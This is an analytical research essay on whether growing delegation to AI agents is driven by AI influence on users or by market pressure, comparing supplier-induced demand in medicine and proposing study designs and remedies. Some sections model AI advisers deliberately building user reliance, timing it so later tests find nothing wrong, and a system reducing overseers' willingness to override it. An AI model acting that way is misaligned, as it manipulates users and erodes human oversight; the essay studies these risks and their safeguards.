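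The campaign shows that users can get a company to bring back an AI system it has withdrawn, but it is weak evidence that AI systems influence people to keep using them. The posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a campaign's hashtag are likely to feel more strongly than other users. By January 2026, just 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, according to OpenAI (2026). Lai also found that much of the anger was about losing a choice, and people can feel that anger about any product they pay for. Neither study tested whether GPT-4o's own messages had created users' attachment or encouraged anyone to protest.

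Commercial pressure contributed too. OpenAI said it restored GPT-4o after feedback from some paying subscribers, who wanted more time to move their work and liked the model's warmth. If users' attachment kept the model available, that was partly because those users were customers. They were asking for continued access, which is different from asking GPT-4o to make decisions for them.

### A model of growing reliance

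Most of the trials lasted for one session, but people may use the same assistant for years. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives a simple mathematical model of what could happen over that time. Reliance rises each time the adviser sends a message that encourages it, and some of it also fades:

next reliance = (1 − d) × reliance + h × (1 − reliance).

Here *h* measures how strongly the messages build reliance, and *d* how quickly it fades. The factor (1 − reliance) means that growth slows as less independent behaviour remains. With the invented values h = 0.1 and d = 0.05, a finance director who starts with no reliance follows this path:

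| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance | 0 | 0.10 | 0.185 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

Reliance levels off at h/(h + d), or about 0.67, when growth and fading balance. She then follows the advice in two thirds of her decisions. A trial that ended after two rounds would measure a reliance of 0.185, only 28% of the eventual level.

If real-world reliance on AI advice grows with use, short trials understate the effect of long use, but the evidence is mixed. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants felt increasingly understood by the chatbot, but the change in where they would seek advice appeared early and then persisted. Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on AI advisers from the start and became more sceptical only when they saw errors. The fading effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up suggests that a short trial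 could also overstate the lasting effect on someone who asks a chatbot once and never returns.

### When building reliance pays

Oberman also works out when an adviser rewarded for users' approval would maximize its reward by building reliance. In each round, it can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that encourages dependence. The less helpful answer lowers approval by *c* in that round. But users who rely on the adviser question its answers less and rate them higher, so each unit of reliance adds *a* to approval in every later round.

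Let γ be the weight that the adviser's objective gives to approval one round later, relative to approval now. If reliance starts at zero and doesn't fade, one dependence-building message raises it by *h* for good. The extra approval is worth ah(γ + γ² + …), so the message pays off when

ahγ/(1 − γ) > c.

In Oberman's example, a = 1, h = 0.01 and c = 0.1. If γ is 0.9, the message yields 0.09, which is less than c, so it isn't worth sending. Raising γ to 0.95 increases the yield to 0.19, which makes the message worth sending. An adviser can therefore have a reason to build reliance because its objective covers a long relationship, even if that objective doesn't include power or control.

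The gain shrinks as reliance grows, and with γ at 0.95 it no longer outweighs the loss once reliance passes 47%. The adviser's best policy is to send messages that build dependence for 64 rounds and give the most helpful answer after that. Someone who tested the adviser after round 64 would find nothing wrong with its answers.

Whether an adviser builds reliance can also depend on the length of the relationship. Suppose the adviser's objective covers one session, and reliance returns to zero before the next. Sending a dependence-building message in the first round reduces the adviser's reward by 0.1. The adviser gains back 0.097 over a session of 15 rounds and 0.102 over a session of 16. With the same rewards, it would therefore build reliance in the longer sessions but never in the shorter ones.

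For this reason, Oberman considers regular memory resets as a safeguard. If sessions are short enough, a reset removes the incentive to build reliance, but it doesn't limit how much reliance could build up within a session. With h at 0.1 and no fading, reliance could reach 77% by the fifteenth round.

The mathematics also assumes that a reset returns the person's reliance to a low level, but wiping a chatbot's memory may not do that. A finance director who has stopped checking invoices won't start again just because the agent's memory was wiped. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, participants felt more understood by the chatbots as the weeks passed, even though the chatbots kept no memory between conversations.

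Oberman's other safeguard is a cap on reliance that the conversation can't change. The firm could require the finance director to decide a random third of payments before she sees the agent's recommendation, which would keep her reliance at or below two thirds. The cap limits the future harm from bad advice, but the agent could still gain by building reliance up to the limit. Neither safeguard reverses the results of advice she has already followed. A single check before the firm starts using the agent would be less effective than either, because reliance is low then and grows later.

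The model leaves out several ways advice affects people. In Oberman's example, a driver whose assistant recommends a turn may infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route, but the model includes only following the advice or ignoring it. It doesn't cover changes in what people want. It also assumes that people remain as capable on their own as they were at the start. A finance director who hasn't examined an invoice for a year will probably be worse at it, and resets and caps don't address that loss of skill.

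The equation does not account for whether the advice is right, so it predicts the same growth in reliance for an excellent agent and a flattering one. Only the flattering agent's effect would count as AI-driven influence. The model also leaves out competitors, wages and board meetings, and has no threshold at which high reliance leads to a change in permissions.

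## Studies that could separate the two causes

Doctors advise patients on whether to have an operation, and then earn money by performing it. When operations become more common, patients may need them more, or doctors may be talking patients into them, which health economists call supplier-induced demand. They have been trying to tell the two apart since the 1970s. In *Physicians Treating Physicians*, Johnson and Rehavi (2015) take supplier-induced demand to mean that a doctor steers patients away from what the doctor thinks is best for them. AI-driven influence is broader, because a chatbot can exaggerate the savings from automation without any view of what is best for the firm. But in both cases, the missing evidence is what the patient or firm would have chosen after accurate advice.

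### Doctors who seemed to cause births

Early studies found that people had more surgery in areas with more surgeons per head, and researchers took this as a sign that surgeons short of patients were creating work for themselves. But as Gruber and Owings (1994) explain in *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Section Delivery*, if people in an area have generous insurance, they will have more operations and more surgeons will move there, even if no surgeon ever gives bad advice.

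Researchers tried to get around the problem in two stages. They first predicted the number of surgeons in an area from characteristics, such as average wages, that they hoped did not directly affect demand for surgery. They then compared operations with the predicted number of surgeons instead of the real one. Dranove and Wehner (1994), in *Physician-Induced Demand for Childbirths*, applied this method to births and found evidence that obstetricians induce women to have babies, which is implausible. They traced the result to at least two faults. The first stage could not isolate differences in the supply of doctors, and the second did not properly account for patients who travel between areas. Economists largely abandoned the method afterwards.

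Births served here as a placebo outcome, something the supposed cause can't affect. Suppose a study finds that firms whose finance staff use chatbots heavily have dropped more sign-offs on payments. The researchers could run the same calculation on whether those firms had bought online accounting software by 2019, before the chatbots existed. If chatbot use in 2026 appears to cause purchases in 2019, the method is picking up a taste for new software. The placebo needs to be something that this taste would affect. The number of delivery vans a firm owned in 2019 has little to do with a taste for software, so it would probably show no effect even if the method were useless.

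### Changing what the adviser stands to gain

Gruber and Owings wanted to study a change in doctors' incomes that didn't change what patients needed, so they used the fall in US births. Births per head fell by 13.5% between 1970 and 1982, and fell faster in some states than in others. Obstetricians could make up some of the lost income by performing more caesareans, which paid more than ordinary deliveries ($561 more in 1989). In a sample of over 250,000 births, a 10% fall in a state's birth rate was associated with a rise of 0.97 percentage points in the chance of a caesarean. The rise was 1.15 points for women with private insurance, whose caesareans paid best, and 0.65 for women with none.

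This is fairly good evidence of inducement, but the effect is small. The fall in births accounts for only 16% of the growth in first caesareans over the period, or 32% if the growing number of obstetricians is included. Gruber and Owings estimate that a 10% fall in births cost an obstetrician about 5% of income, and that the extra caesareans recovered about 0.5% of income.

The study also had to rely on records the doctors wrote. As birth rates fell, doctors diagnosed more distress in mothers and babies. Births may have become riskier, or doctors may have needed a diagnosis that would justify operating. Adjusting for the diagnoses could therefore remove some of the effect the study was meant to measure. Using the payments agent's own labels to adjust for how "routine" an invoice was carries the same risk.

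Later work gives two more reasons for caution. First, Gruber, Kim and Mayzlin estimated in 1999 that paying doctors an extra $100 for a caesarean raised the caesarean rate by 0.7 percentage points. *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Delivery*, a replication with the same data, found that much of this increase was explained by trends that happened to coincide with the fee changes. It estimated an increase of about one point for an extra $1,000, though the two studies use dollars of different years. Second, some stakes don't seem to affect advice at all. In *Physician induced demand for cesarean sections*, Lefevre (2014) tested whether doctors performed extra caesareans just before their days off and, across more than 1.3 million deliveries, estimated an effect close to zero.

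A researcher can run two copies of a payments vendor's help assistant, one with instructions to sell the upgrade and one without, and put the same 500 questions to both. That would show how a commercial stake can change the advice. To find out what real stakes do, the researcher would need a change in the vendor's earnings that doesn't directly affect customers. For example, a bank might start paying the vendor a commission on every automatically released payment in some countries but not in others. If the assistant then recommends automatic release more often in the countries with the commission, and more customers there switch it on, the stake is the likely reason. The price to customers has to stay the same throughout, because otherwise they may be responding to a price change.

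This design would miss a pro-AI bias that a model learned from its training text. That bias doesn't depend on commissions, so it would be equally strong in every country and cancel out of the comparison.

### Patients who know as much as the doctor

Johnson and Rehavi compared mothers who were doctors with other mothers, mainly using 582,528 first births in California between 1996 and 2005. At least one parent in each couple had a degree, and 3,286 of the mothers were doctors. In most hospitals, doctors were 2.14 percentage points (about 7%) less likely than comparable mothers to have a caesarean. All of the difference came from operations that the obstetrician recommended after labour had begun, when a patient can't easily get a second opinion. In Texas, where the records include doctors' specialties, the gap was three to four percentage points for mothers in the most relevant specialties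 and much smaller for mothers in other specialties.

Doctors could differ from other mothers in many ways besides knowledge. The best evidence that knowledge matters comes from hospitals owned by a health insurer. The insurer paid nearly all its doctors a salary and covered the cost of operations, so it lost money on unnecessary caesareans. Among mothers who weren't doctors, the caesarean rate was about five percentage points lower in those hospitals than elsewhere. Mothers who were doctors had the same rate in both, after adjustment for age, health and other factors.

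A simple difference in taste can't easily explain this. If doctors just disliked surgery, they should have had fewer caesareans than other mothers everywhere, but in the insurer's hospitals their unadjusted rate was 4.9 percentage points higher. They also don't seem to have taken more risks to avoid operations, since they had fewer infections and their babies had fewer injuries. Johnson and Rehavi can't entirely rule out professional courtesy, or some unmeasured difference between the doctors who chose the insurer's hospitals and those who didn't.

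Their model of the obstetrician's choice is also useful for thinking about AI. Let *z* be how much a patient needs a caesarean, *z\** the level of need at which the operation becomes medically right, π the extra profit from operating, and *p* the chance that the patient can judge for herself. An informed patient refuses a bad recommendation and thinks less of the doctor, while an uninformed one agrees to whatever the doctor suggests. In the simplest version, the doctor recommends the operation when

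z ≥ z\* − (1 − p)π/(2p).

When π is 0.2, the doctor lowers the bar by 0.9 if only one patient in ten can judge, by 0.1 if half can, and by about 0.01 if nine in ten can. So informed patients are better at resisting advice, and they may also get different advice.

A study of payments could compare finance directors who used to investigate fraud with directors who never did. In each group, some would consult an assistant with a stake in the upgrade and others an assistant without one. If the assistant's advice misleads people, the stake should change what the directors without fraud experience do but have little effect on the former investigators. Market pressure wouldn't obviously produce that pattern, since a rival's faster payments threaten both groups.

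Comparing experts with novices directly would be much less informative. A former investigator may hand over more because she can write better rules for the agent and will notice when it goes wrong. In Claude Code, a prompt from an expert set off more than twice as many actions as one from a novice. The researchers would also have to decide whether to let the assistant see whom it is talking to. If it writes more carefully for someone who asks about forged bank details, the gap will include that difference, whereas giving everyone the same text would measure only resistance.

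### A two-by-two experiment

The most direct way to separate the two causes is to assign them at random. Take 400 firms that resemble the kitchen-equipment supplier, all of which still require the sign-off. Half of the finance directors get an ordinary chatbot's answer to the question of whether to drop it, and the other half get the same answer after independent accountants have corrected it. Separately, half of each group read a true report on how many of their competitors have automated payments, and the other half read a report of the same length about something else. Six months later, the researchers look at the agent's permissions. Suppose these percentages of firms have dropped the sign-off:

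| | Unrelated report | News that rivals are automating |
|---|---|---|
| **Corrected advice** | 20 | 32 |
| **Ordinary advice** | 26 | 46 |

The definition of influence compares the advice that firms actually get with an accurate version. In the first column, influence is therefore 26 − 20 = 6 percentage points. Among directors who have read about their rivals, it is 46 − 32 = 14 points. The news adds 12 points with corrected advice and 20 with ordinary advice. The interaction between the two causes is 14 − 6 = 8 points.

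Four hundred firms would be enough to detect influence of this size on average, but not the interaction. With 100 firms in each group, the average influence of 10 points has a standard error of about 4.5, while the interaction of 8 points has a standard error of about 9. An 80% chance of detecting the interaction would require roughly 1,000 firms in each group, and 4,000 finance directors are hard to recruit. Recording the largest payment, in dollars, that the agent may release alone would give more information about each firm than a yes or no.

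The ordinary chatbot might advise more caution than the accountants do, in which case its influence would be negative, which would also be a finding. Using ordinary advice also makes the experiment easier to defend, because no director gets worse advice than she could have got by asking for it herself.

The news about rivals needs more care than the advice because its effect depends on what each director already believed. A director who thought that 60% of her competitors had automated will feel less pressure when she reads that 30% have, and one who thought 10% had will feel more. If the sample includes both, the average effect could be near zero even if the news changed many decisions. The researchers should ask each director for her estimate before giving her the news, then analyze those who guessed too high separately from those who guessed too low.

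Even then, the news changes only what directors believe about rivals, not the finance director's wage, the vendor's prices or what the owners want to hear, so 12 points would be an estimate of only one kind of market pressure. The advice would also leave out some AI influence, such as the agent omitting near misses from its monthly summary. A trial of one conversation could also understate influence that builds up over years of reliance. Researchers could include the summaries only if the vendor let them randomise what its own agent reports.

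If firms in different groups copied each other, the difference between the groups would shrink. To limit this, researchers could assign whole trades or regions to the same treatment, but the study would then need many trades or regions.

Many directors won't read what they are sent. When Alibaba gave randomly chosen customer-service staff an AI assistant, the effect of using it was about four times the effect of having access, according to *Generative AI in Action* (2026), which implies that access raised use by only about 25 percentage points. If only 25% of directors read what they were sent, an influence of 10 points among readers would appear as 2.5 points in the experiment.

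### Releases, defaults and outages

Without an experiment, researchers can look for sudden changes that were not intended to affect delegation. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) treats new models and price cuts as shocks to the supply of AI, and tests each date separately. Ratings changed after a price cut on 1 March 2023 and after several later releases, with no sign of a change already under way. Because this happened on several dates, an unrelated event is a less likely explanation. However, the separate tests found few effects on the number of reviews.

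Several things often change around the time a model is released. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) found that opinion on Reddit soured after the release of Claude 4.1, but Anthropic had announced weekly usage limits about two weeks before the release and introduced them about three weeks after it. This problem is worse for studies of delegation, because a new model does better work and may also write more convincingly about it.

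The date each user starts using an AI tool doesn't reliably separate the two causes either. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) points out that a developer may install Claude Code because she has just decided to write a program in a language she doesn't know, so her plan explains both the installation and what she does next. *Beyond Code* (2025), a paper on large language models in software development, argues for studying sudden losses of access instead, because a loss affects everyone at once, whatever their plans.

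Changes of default are promising to study because they move users who made no decision. Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code in August 2026, but for the time being it kept the old default for large companies' accounts and for customers who reach the models through its programming interface or other firms' clouds. Suppose, using invented figures, that automatic approval rose from 40% to 75% of sessions on team plans over those weeks, and from 38% to 42% on large companies' accounts. The change of default would then account for about 31 points of the 35-point rise on team plans. However, Anthropic also stopped charging individual and team plans for the automated check on 7 August, and this price cut could explain part of the difference.

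This would measure a vendor's decision, which is a market cause, but the same event could also help researchers study influence. People who had never chosen a setting gained weeks of experience with an agent that runs unsupervised. If they went on to give it more authority elsewhere than similar people whose default changed later, their own enthusiasm could not explain the difference. It must have come from their experience of the agent's work or its messages. No published study seems to have used the August change in this way.

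Several studies, all in finance, have used outages of ChatGPT. Singapore Management University reports that stock trading fell by roughly 10% during outages. Xiaoxue He's *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* looked at small investors' trading in five-minute intervals and found 5.6% less volume during outages, with no effect in a placebo test. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found a similar result among professionals when Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023. Analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same Italian firms.

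Outage studies provide good evidence that people use AI when they make financial decisions, but they don't show that it misleads them. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (2025) found that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 3–5% more a year than those that didn't, and used outages to support the claim that AI was the reason. Investors who trade less when they lose a useful tool are behaving sensibly. Outage studies also compare the chatbot's advice with no advice, which overstates influence whenever some of the advice is sound. Outages are also too short to affect much delegation. For example, a firm's payments agent keeps its permissions when ChatGPT is down for an afternoon.

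### The withdrawal of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government accidentally created a longer experiment. Anthropic released a new model, Fable 5, on 9 June. On 12 June the government ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for all foreigners, including its own foreign employees, as Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at scale, so it shut both models down for everyone, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Access returned on 1 July. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) stresses that a government can order such a withdrawal without notice. The lack of notice helps researchers because nobody could prepare for the shutdown.

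Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 developers who used Fable 5 in its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The first group named Fable 5 in 82% of their code submissions before the Fable 5 shutdown, 0.9% during it and 27% afterwards. During the shutdown, they named Opus 4.8 in about three quarters of their submissions. The share of submissions they accepted into their projects within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable 5 (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3).

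Hua included a placebo test, comparing the weeks before Fable 5 existed with the shutdown. Nobody had the model in either period, so the difference should be about zero. It was −2.6 points, with an interval that includes zero. This estimate is larger in size than the main one, which suggests that the study couldn't have detected a small effect. There was also little room for improvement, because developers were already accepting well over 90% of these submissions.

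The study measures output, not delegation, but a few of its results are relevant to delegation. Developers accepted their own code in 95% of 2,019 sampled submissions, and nobody else had approved the code in 90% of them. Developers who trusted Fable 5 more than its replacement might have spent less time checking its work and accepted it sooner. The share they accepted within an hour didn't change, though the interval runs from −5.8 to +5.8 points. When they lost Fable 5, developers gave the work to another model, and they submitted slightly more code per day during the shutdown than before the release (5.0 submissions against 4.8).

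Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, suggests the same. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a post on a personal website, reports that Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of the release to 17.6% in late June, while total traffic grew. The Chinese company Z.ai released a cheap competing model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June, so part of the fall might have happened anyway. OpenRouter's users can also switch between models easily.

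If developers kept delegating as much as before the shutdown, that would not show that Fable 5's own messages hadn't been driving delegation. Developers had known the model for only three days, and most of them moved to another model from the same company that probably describes its work in a similar way. Comparing delegation before and after Fable 5's return is also difficult, because other conditions changed. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that the model came back with a weekly usage cap and a plan to change how users paid.

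A better study could use Anthropic's permission logs to check whether the same people approved more actions by hand after 12 June, and whether those who moved to a competitor's model behaved differently from those who moved to Opus 4.8. Any difference between the two groups could still come from other features of the models, such as the quality of their work. To isolate the effect of what the models said, researchers would have to find tasks on which both models made equally few errors.

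### Signs in ordinary records

Delegation beyond the point where it is profitable is one pattern that would count as evidence even without an experiment. A one-minute check by the finance director costs about $1.67. If one invoice in 1,000 is fraudulent and she would always notice, checking is worthwhile for invoices above about $1,670. A firm that stops checking $20,000 invoices saves $1.67 on each but takes on an expected loss of $20, which suggests that somebody has given it a wrong impression.

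However, the wrong impression may have come from a consultant, or there may be no wrong impression. A firm can knowingly lose money on unchecked payments to keep up with a faster rival. The check may also be worth less than it seems. In an Anthropic test, 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the company's automated check blocked 89%. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, but if a finance director caught only 13.6% of fraudulent invoices, her check would break even on invoices of about $12,300 instead of $1,670. If software catches more than she does, dropping her check could save money on invoices of any size.

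Growth in delegation where there is no competition would also count against rivalry as the only cause, though not much against cost or usefulness. A water company with a local monopoly can't lose customers to a faster rival, and a household has no customers to lose, but both still have bills to pay. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* reports a survey in which people wanted more automation when they expected it to save them money. They also wanted more when they trusted the AI or had used it for that task before. Trust and previous use could each come from good experience or from a flattering impression.

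Decisions that vary with the chatbot a firm consults would be stronger evidence of AI influence. For example, firms that ask one company's chatbot might drop the human sign-off twice as often as firms that ask another's. That difference could also arise because adventurous firms prefer the first chatbot. Researchers could reduce this problem by studying firms that use whichever chatbot came with office software they had chosen years earlier for other reasons. They would also have to check the chatbots' answers, because the one that recommends automation more often may be right. If every chatbot favors automation equally, decisions won't vary with the chatbot even when all of them influence people.

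For market pressure, the equivalent sign is delegation that follows prices and rivals whichever chatbot a firm uses, and that falls when the pressure does. Caesareans followed this pattern in Gruber and Owings's data, responding as strongly when birth rates rose as when they fell. Delegation may be slower to reverse, because a firm that has let its accounts clerks go can't restore their checks as soon as a rival slows down. The pattern can also hide AI influence on the firm that moved first. If 30 suppliers drop the sign-off within weeks of the same competitor, that competitor's finance director is the most useful person to interview, because the competitor had no rival to follow.

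## What the cause implies for risk and safeguards

A trial that could show why firms like the kitchen-equipment supplier are delegating to AI would probably take a year or more to organise and run, but the firm has to decide about its sign-off now. The argument for finding the cause first has three premises:

1. Different causes respond to different remedies.
2. People can learn the cause in time to act on it.
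3. Acting on a wrong diagnosis is costly.

Each of the three premises is only partly true. If all three were fully true, firms and regulators should find out what is driving delegation before they choose a safeguard. As it is, they may sometimes have reason to act before they know the cause, just as doctors sometimes start treatment before test results come back.

### When one remedy is enough

In each of the two imaginary trades, 80 firms in 100 dropped the sign-off when they faced both tilted advice and commercial pressure. If the remedies worked perfectly, these numbers would drop it instead:

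| Remedy | Kitchen-equipment suppliers | Furniture wholesalers |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 80 | 80 |
| **Correct the advice** | 40 | 75 |
| **Remove the pressure** | 20 | 70 |
| **Both** | 10 | 10 |

Either remedy alone prevents many cases among the suppliers, but once the pressure is gone, correcting the advice prevents only 10 more. Among the wholesalers, whichever remedy is applied first prevents almost no cases, and adding the other prevents at least 60.

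Costs can therefore change which choice is best. Suppose that preventing one case is worth one point a year and that each remedy costs 15 points a year. For the suppliers, removing the pressure alone is worth 60 − 15 = 45 points, more than the 70 − 30 = 40 from using both. For the wholesalers, using both is also worth 40 points, but correcting the advice alone loses 10 and removing the pressure alone loses 5, so a regulator who tried the remedies one at a time would probably abandon both.

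(Counting every prevented case as a gain is too simple, because some of these firms would have been better off automating.)

### Whether it is worth waiting to find out

Suppose the regulator doesn't know which of the two trades it is dealing with, and thinks each equally likely. Using both remedies yields 40 points in either trade. Knowing which trade it was would raise the average to 42.5, because the regulator could save money on the suppliers. If it did nothing for a year while it investigated, it would lose 40 points and need 16 years to recover them at 2.5 points a year.

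Waiting makes more sense when the remedies subtract more points. If each subtracts 30, using both yields only 10 in either trade. A regulator that knew it was dealing with the suppliers would remove only the pressure and get 30 points, so knowing which trade it faced would raise the average from 10 to 20. Waiting a year would then lose 10 points and gain 10 in each later year.

Delay can also make a remedy largely useless. In the bakery trade, chatbots persuaded five firms, which led 65 others to follow, and correcting the chatbots a year late reversed only five cases. A diagnosis can go out of date before researchers finish it, because a vendor may change the model, price or default settings.

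### What a wrong diagnosis would miss

Suppose the kitchen-equipment firm drops the sign-off because its rivals pay faster, but everyone blames the chatbot's advice. The developer corrects the advice, and the finance director now reads a full account of the fraud risk, most of which she already knew. She drops the sign-off anyway, because her rivals still pay suppliers on the day an invoice arrives, her owners still want some automation to report, and the vendor's cheapest version still pays without sign-off.

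If the agent's summaries misled her but the regulator blames competition, the regulator might require a person to approve every payment above $5,000. She would have formal authority over those payments, but she would still rely on summaries that leave out near misses, so she would approve whatever the agent proposed and the agent would keep the real authority. The same summaries could also lead her to let the agent run credit checks, which the rule doesn't cover.

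Or removing her check may not have been a mistake. If the agent catches more fraud than she does, restoring it would cost about $40,000 a year and achieve little.

These mistakes aren't equally serious. Accurate advice is useful even if bad advice wasn't the cause, but a rule also binds firms that had good reasons to automate. So the third premise applies mainly to remedies that are expensive or hard to undo.

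### Whether obedient AI would be enough

How much the diagnosis matters in the long run depends partly on a dispute about gradual disempowerment. The dispute is over whether competition alone could cause people to lose control of society, even if AI systems did what people wanted and told them the truth.

The researcher Tom Davidson thinks the convincing accounts of how people gradually lose power either need misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few humans. People would lose their wages, but some would still own the companies and machines, and AI could invest the profits for them. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful advisers to warn them that they were about to lose control. Davidson guesses that a world where AI is aligned and everyone still loses power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe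 caused by misaligned AI. He also thinks that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, and that a slow problem would leave time to respond.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that the leaders would need to cooperate. They could ask their AI systems where each way of running a company or country would lead, and reject any that would leave them powerless.

David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, replies with a model of two competing teams of people and AI. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B gives its AI the same goal but insists that its humans stay in charge. The more powerful team survives, and Krueger expects that to be A, with its humans no longer in power. Greenblatt questions why only one team can survive. If alignment is solved, B's AI can compete just as hard as A's and still let people decide how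 to use what the team gains, so B gives up almost nothing by keeping its humans in charge.

Greenblatt traces his disagreement with Krueger to the "alignment tax", the performance a team sacrifices to keep its AI under control. He thinks a single sacrifice may be enough, and that Krueger expects it to continue. A single 5% loss leaves a team with 95% of the strength it would otherwise have had, but a 5% loss every year leaves it with 36% after 20 years. Krueger thinks checking that a system deserves trust will stay expensive, so teams that skip the checks will keep getting ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that those who don't prioritize power are likely to lose influence to those who do, even if the AI is aligned.

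Kulveit doubts that the people nominally in charge control their institutions even now. He gives the example of Britain's tax office, which collects money in the King's name although the King has little say in how the government spends it. A government's AI would probably serve the government as an institution rather than its ministers, who might end up approving whatever the AI produced. In an interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours, another co-author, David Duvenaud, compares future owners of capital to the English aristocrats, who owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Duvenaud admits he has no conclusive argument that people would lose even a small share of the machines' output.

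The comparison with kings is imperfect, because Charles I lost his power in a civil war, not gradually through competition. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes the related criticism that gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, assume people don't challenge the AI systems.

Part of the dispute is about the word "aligned". Kulveit uses it for AI that does roughly what its developer wants and approves of. Kulveit agrees that disempowerment would require misalignment if "aligned" meant that an AI did what humanity would want on reflection.

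The rest is about whether well-informed people can cooperate. Davidson expects the leaders to face a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation can last. In the game between the kitchen-equipment firm and its rival, suppose each keeps the sign-off until the other drops it, and then drops it for good. A firm that drops it first earns 12 that year and 7 a year afterwards, instead of 10 every year. If δ is the weight it gives to profits one year later, relative to profits now, keeping the sign-off is at least as good when

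10/(1 − δ) ≥ 12 + 7δ/(1 − δ), that is, when δ ≥ 0.4.

Most firms care about next year's profits more than that, so self-interest could preserve the sign-off. But that would require each firm to see whether the other still checks its payments, and finance directors usually can't. Davidson's argument is therefore more convincing for a few AI companies that watch each other closely than for hundreds of suppliers.

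If Davidson and Greenblatt are right, people's main protection is truthful advice, and AI influence is dangerous because it corrupts that advice. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, people could lose control even with honest chatbots. Both views rest mostly on historical comparisons and simple models. Davidson also expects only a few dozen people to keep power, so his view is only mildly reassuring for everyone else.

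### Whether the route matters

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, describes how a similar outcome could arise without competition. Clark imagines a capable AI system whose goal is human welfare. Its overseers might override it because of liability or political pressure, even when doing so does not improve welfare. The system can therefore advance its goal by making overrides less likely, and it can do this without harming anyone. People would keep the right to stop it but would never use it. Kulveit and colleagues describe competition leading to the same result, and Clark takes this as evidence that we should worry about the end state rather than any particular route to it.

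This is a good reason to measure how much control people have left, whatever is reducing it. But the right remedy may still depend on the cause. Diabetes and high blood pressure can both destroy the kidneys, and doctors measure kidney function in either case, but they can't treat high blood pressure with insulin.

Clark's distinction between trust and capture also depends on what causes a person to defer to the AI. When the finance director stops overruling the payments agent, her approvals look the same whether she stopped because she has an accurate view of its work, which is trust, or because the agent has distorted what she knows, which is capture.

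The argument holds only if the system sees no benefit in being corrected, which may often be untrue. A system that expects the director to catch some of its mistakes has a reason to want her to keep checking.

### Correcting AI influence

Developers can train models to give more neutral advice and let outsiders audit the results. An auditor could ask a model the same question about a human clerk and a software agent with identical records, and check whether each answer mentions fraud. The test is easy to run, but auditors would have to repeat it for every new model and agree on what an accurate answer is. A developer could also overcorrect, so that its model's advice discourages firms from useful automation.

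Audits can also discourage a system that misleads people on purpose. Clark works out when such a system gains by influencing its overseers:

gain = qΔ − c − p(d′ − d).

Here *q* is the chance that the attempt works, Δ is what the system gains if it does, and *c* is what the system gives up by trying. The attempt provokes people to step in with probability *p*, which changes the system's expected loss from human intervention from *d* to *d′*. In invented units, let q = 0.5, Δ = 4, c = 0.5, p = 0.1 and d′ − d = 10. The net gain is qΔ − c − p(d′ − d) = 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the system benefits from trying. If audits double the chance of provoking an intervention to 0.2, the net gain becomes −0.5. Deterrence does not work on a bias that a model absorbed from enthusiastic articles, because the model isn't carrying out a plan. The developer would have to retrain it.

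The finance director could also get a second opinion. Another company's chatbot may be biased the same way, so an accountant who has no stake in the software and doesn't get the answer from a chatbot would be better. Suppose dropping her checks saves $40,000 a year, and she thinks the added fraud is equally likely to cost $20,000 or $60,000. On average she breaks even. If an accountant could tell her which figure was right, she would drop the checks only if it was $20,000, and would then gain $20,000, so the advice is worth $10,000 a year on average. For a firm with 50 invoices a month, the accountant's fee might exceed the most it could save.

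Conflict-of-interest rules offer another model. US law generally bars doctors from referring Medicare patients for certain services, such as laboratory tests, to businesses in which they or their close relatives have a financial interest. The government doesn't have to prove that a doctor meant to profit. This approach would suit AI because its intentions are hard to establish. A similar rule could stop a vendor's help assistant from recommending the vendor's own upgrade, or ban commissions on automatically released payments.

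One drawback of the rule is that customers would hear less from the company that knows the product best. The rule would also need careful limits. Every AI developer gains when people use more AI, so a strict version would stop chatbots from giving any advice about AI. The American rules have accumulated many exceptions, and hospitals employ lawyers to interpret them. The rule also would not remove a bias that came from training text.

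The EU's ban on harmful manipulation carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It could deter vendors from offering assistants that push customers into serious losses. Extending the ban to chatbots that recommend automation slightly too often would make regulators decide how strongly a chatbot may recommend it, and developers might respond by making their models refuse questions about whether to automate.

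### Reducing commercial pressure

In the game between the two firms, a rule requiring both to keep the sign-off is worth 3 a year to each. But real firms differ, and a common rule also binds those that should automate. In an example with 100 firms, each spends $40,000 a year on checks, and their expected yearly losses without checks are spread evenly between zero and $100,000. If all 100 would otherwise drop the checks, the rule saves the 60 firms with the higher losses an average of $30,000 each, or $1.8 million in total. It costs the other 40 an average of $20,000 each, or $800,000. Accurate advice would bring the same benefit without that cost if no competitive pressure stopped firms from following it.

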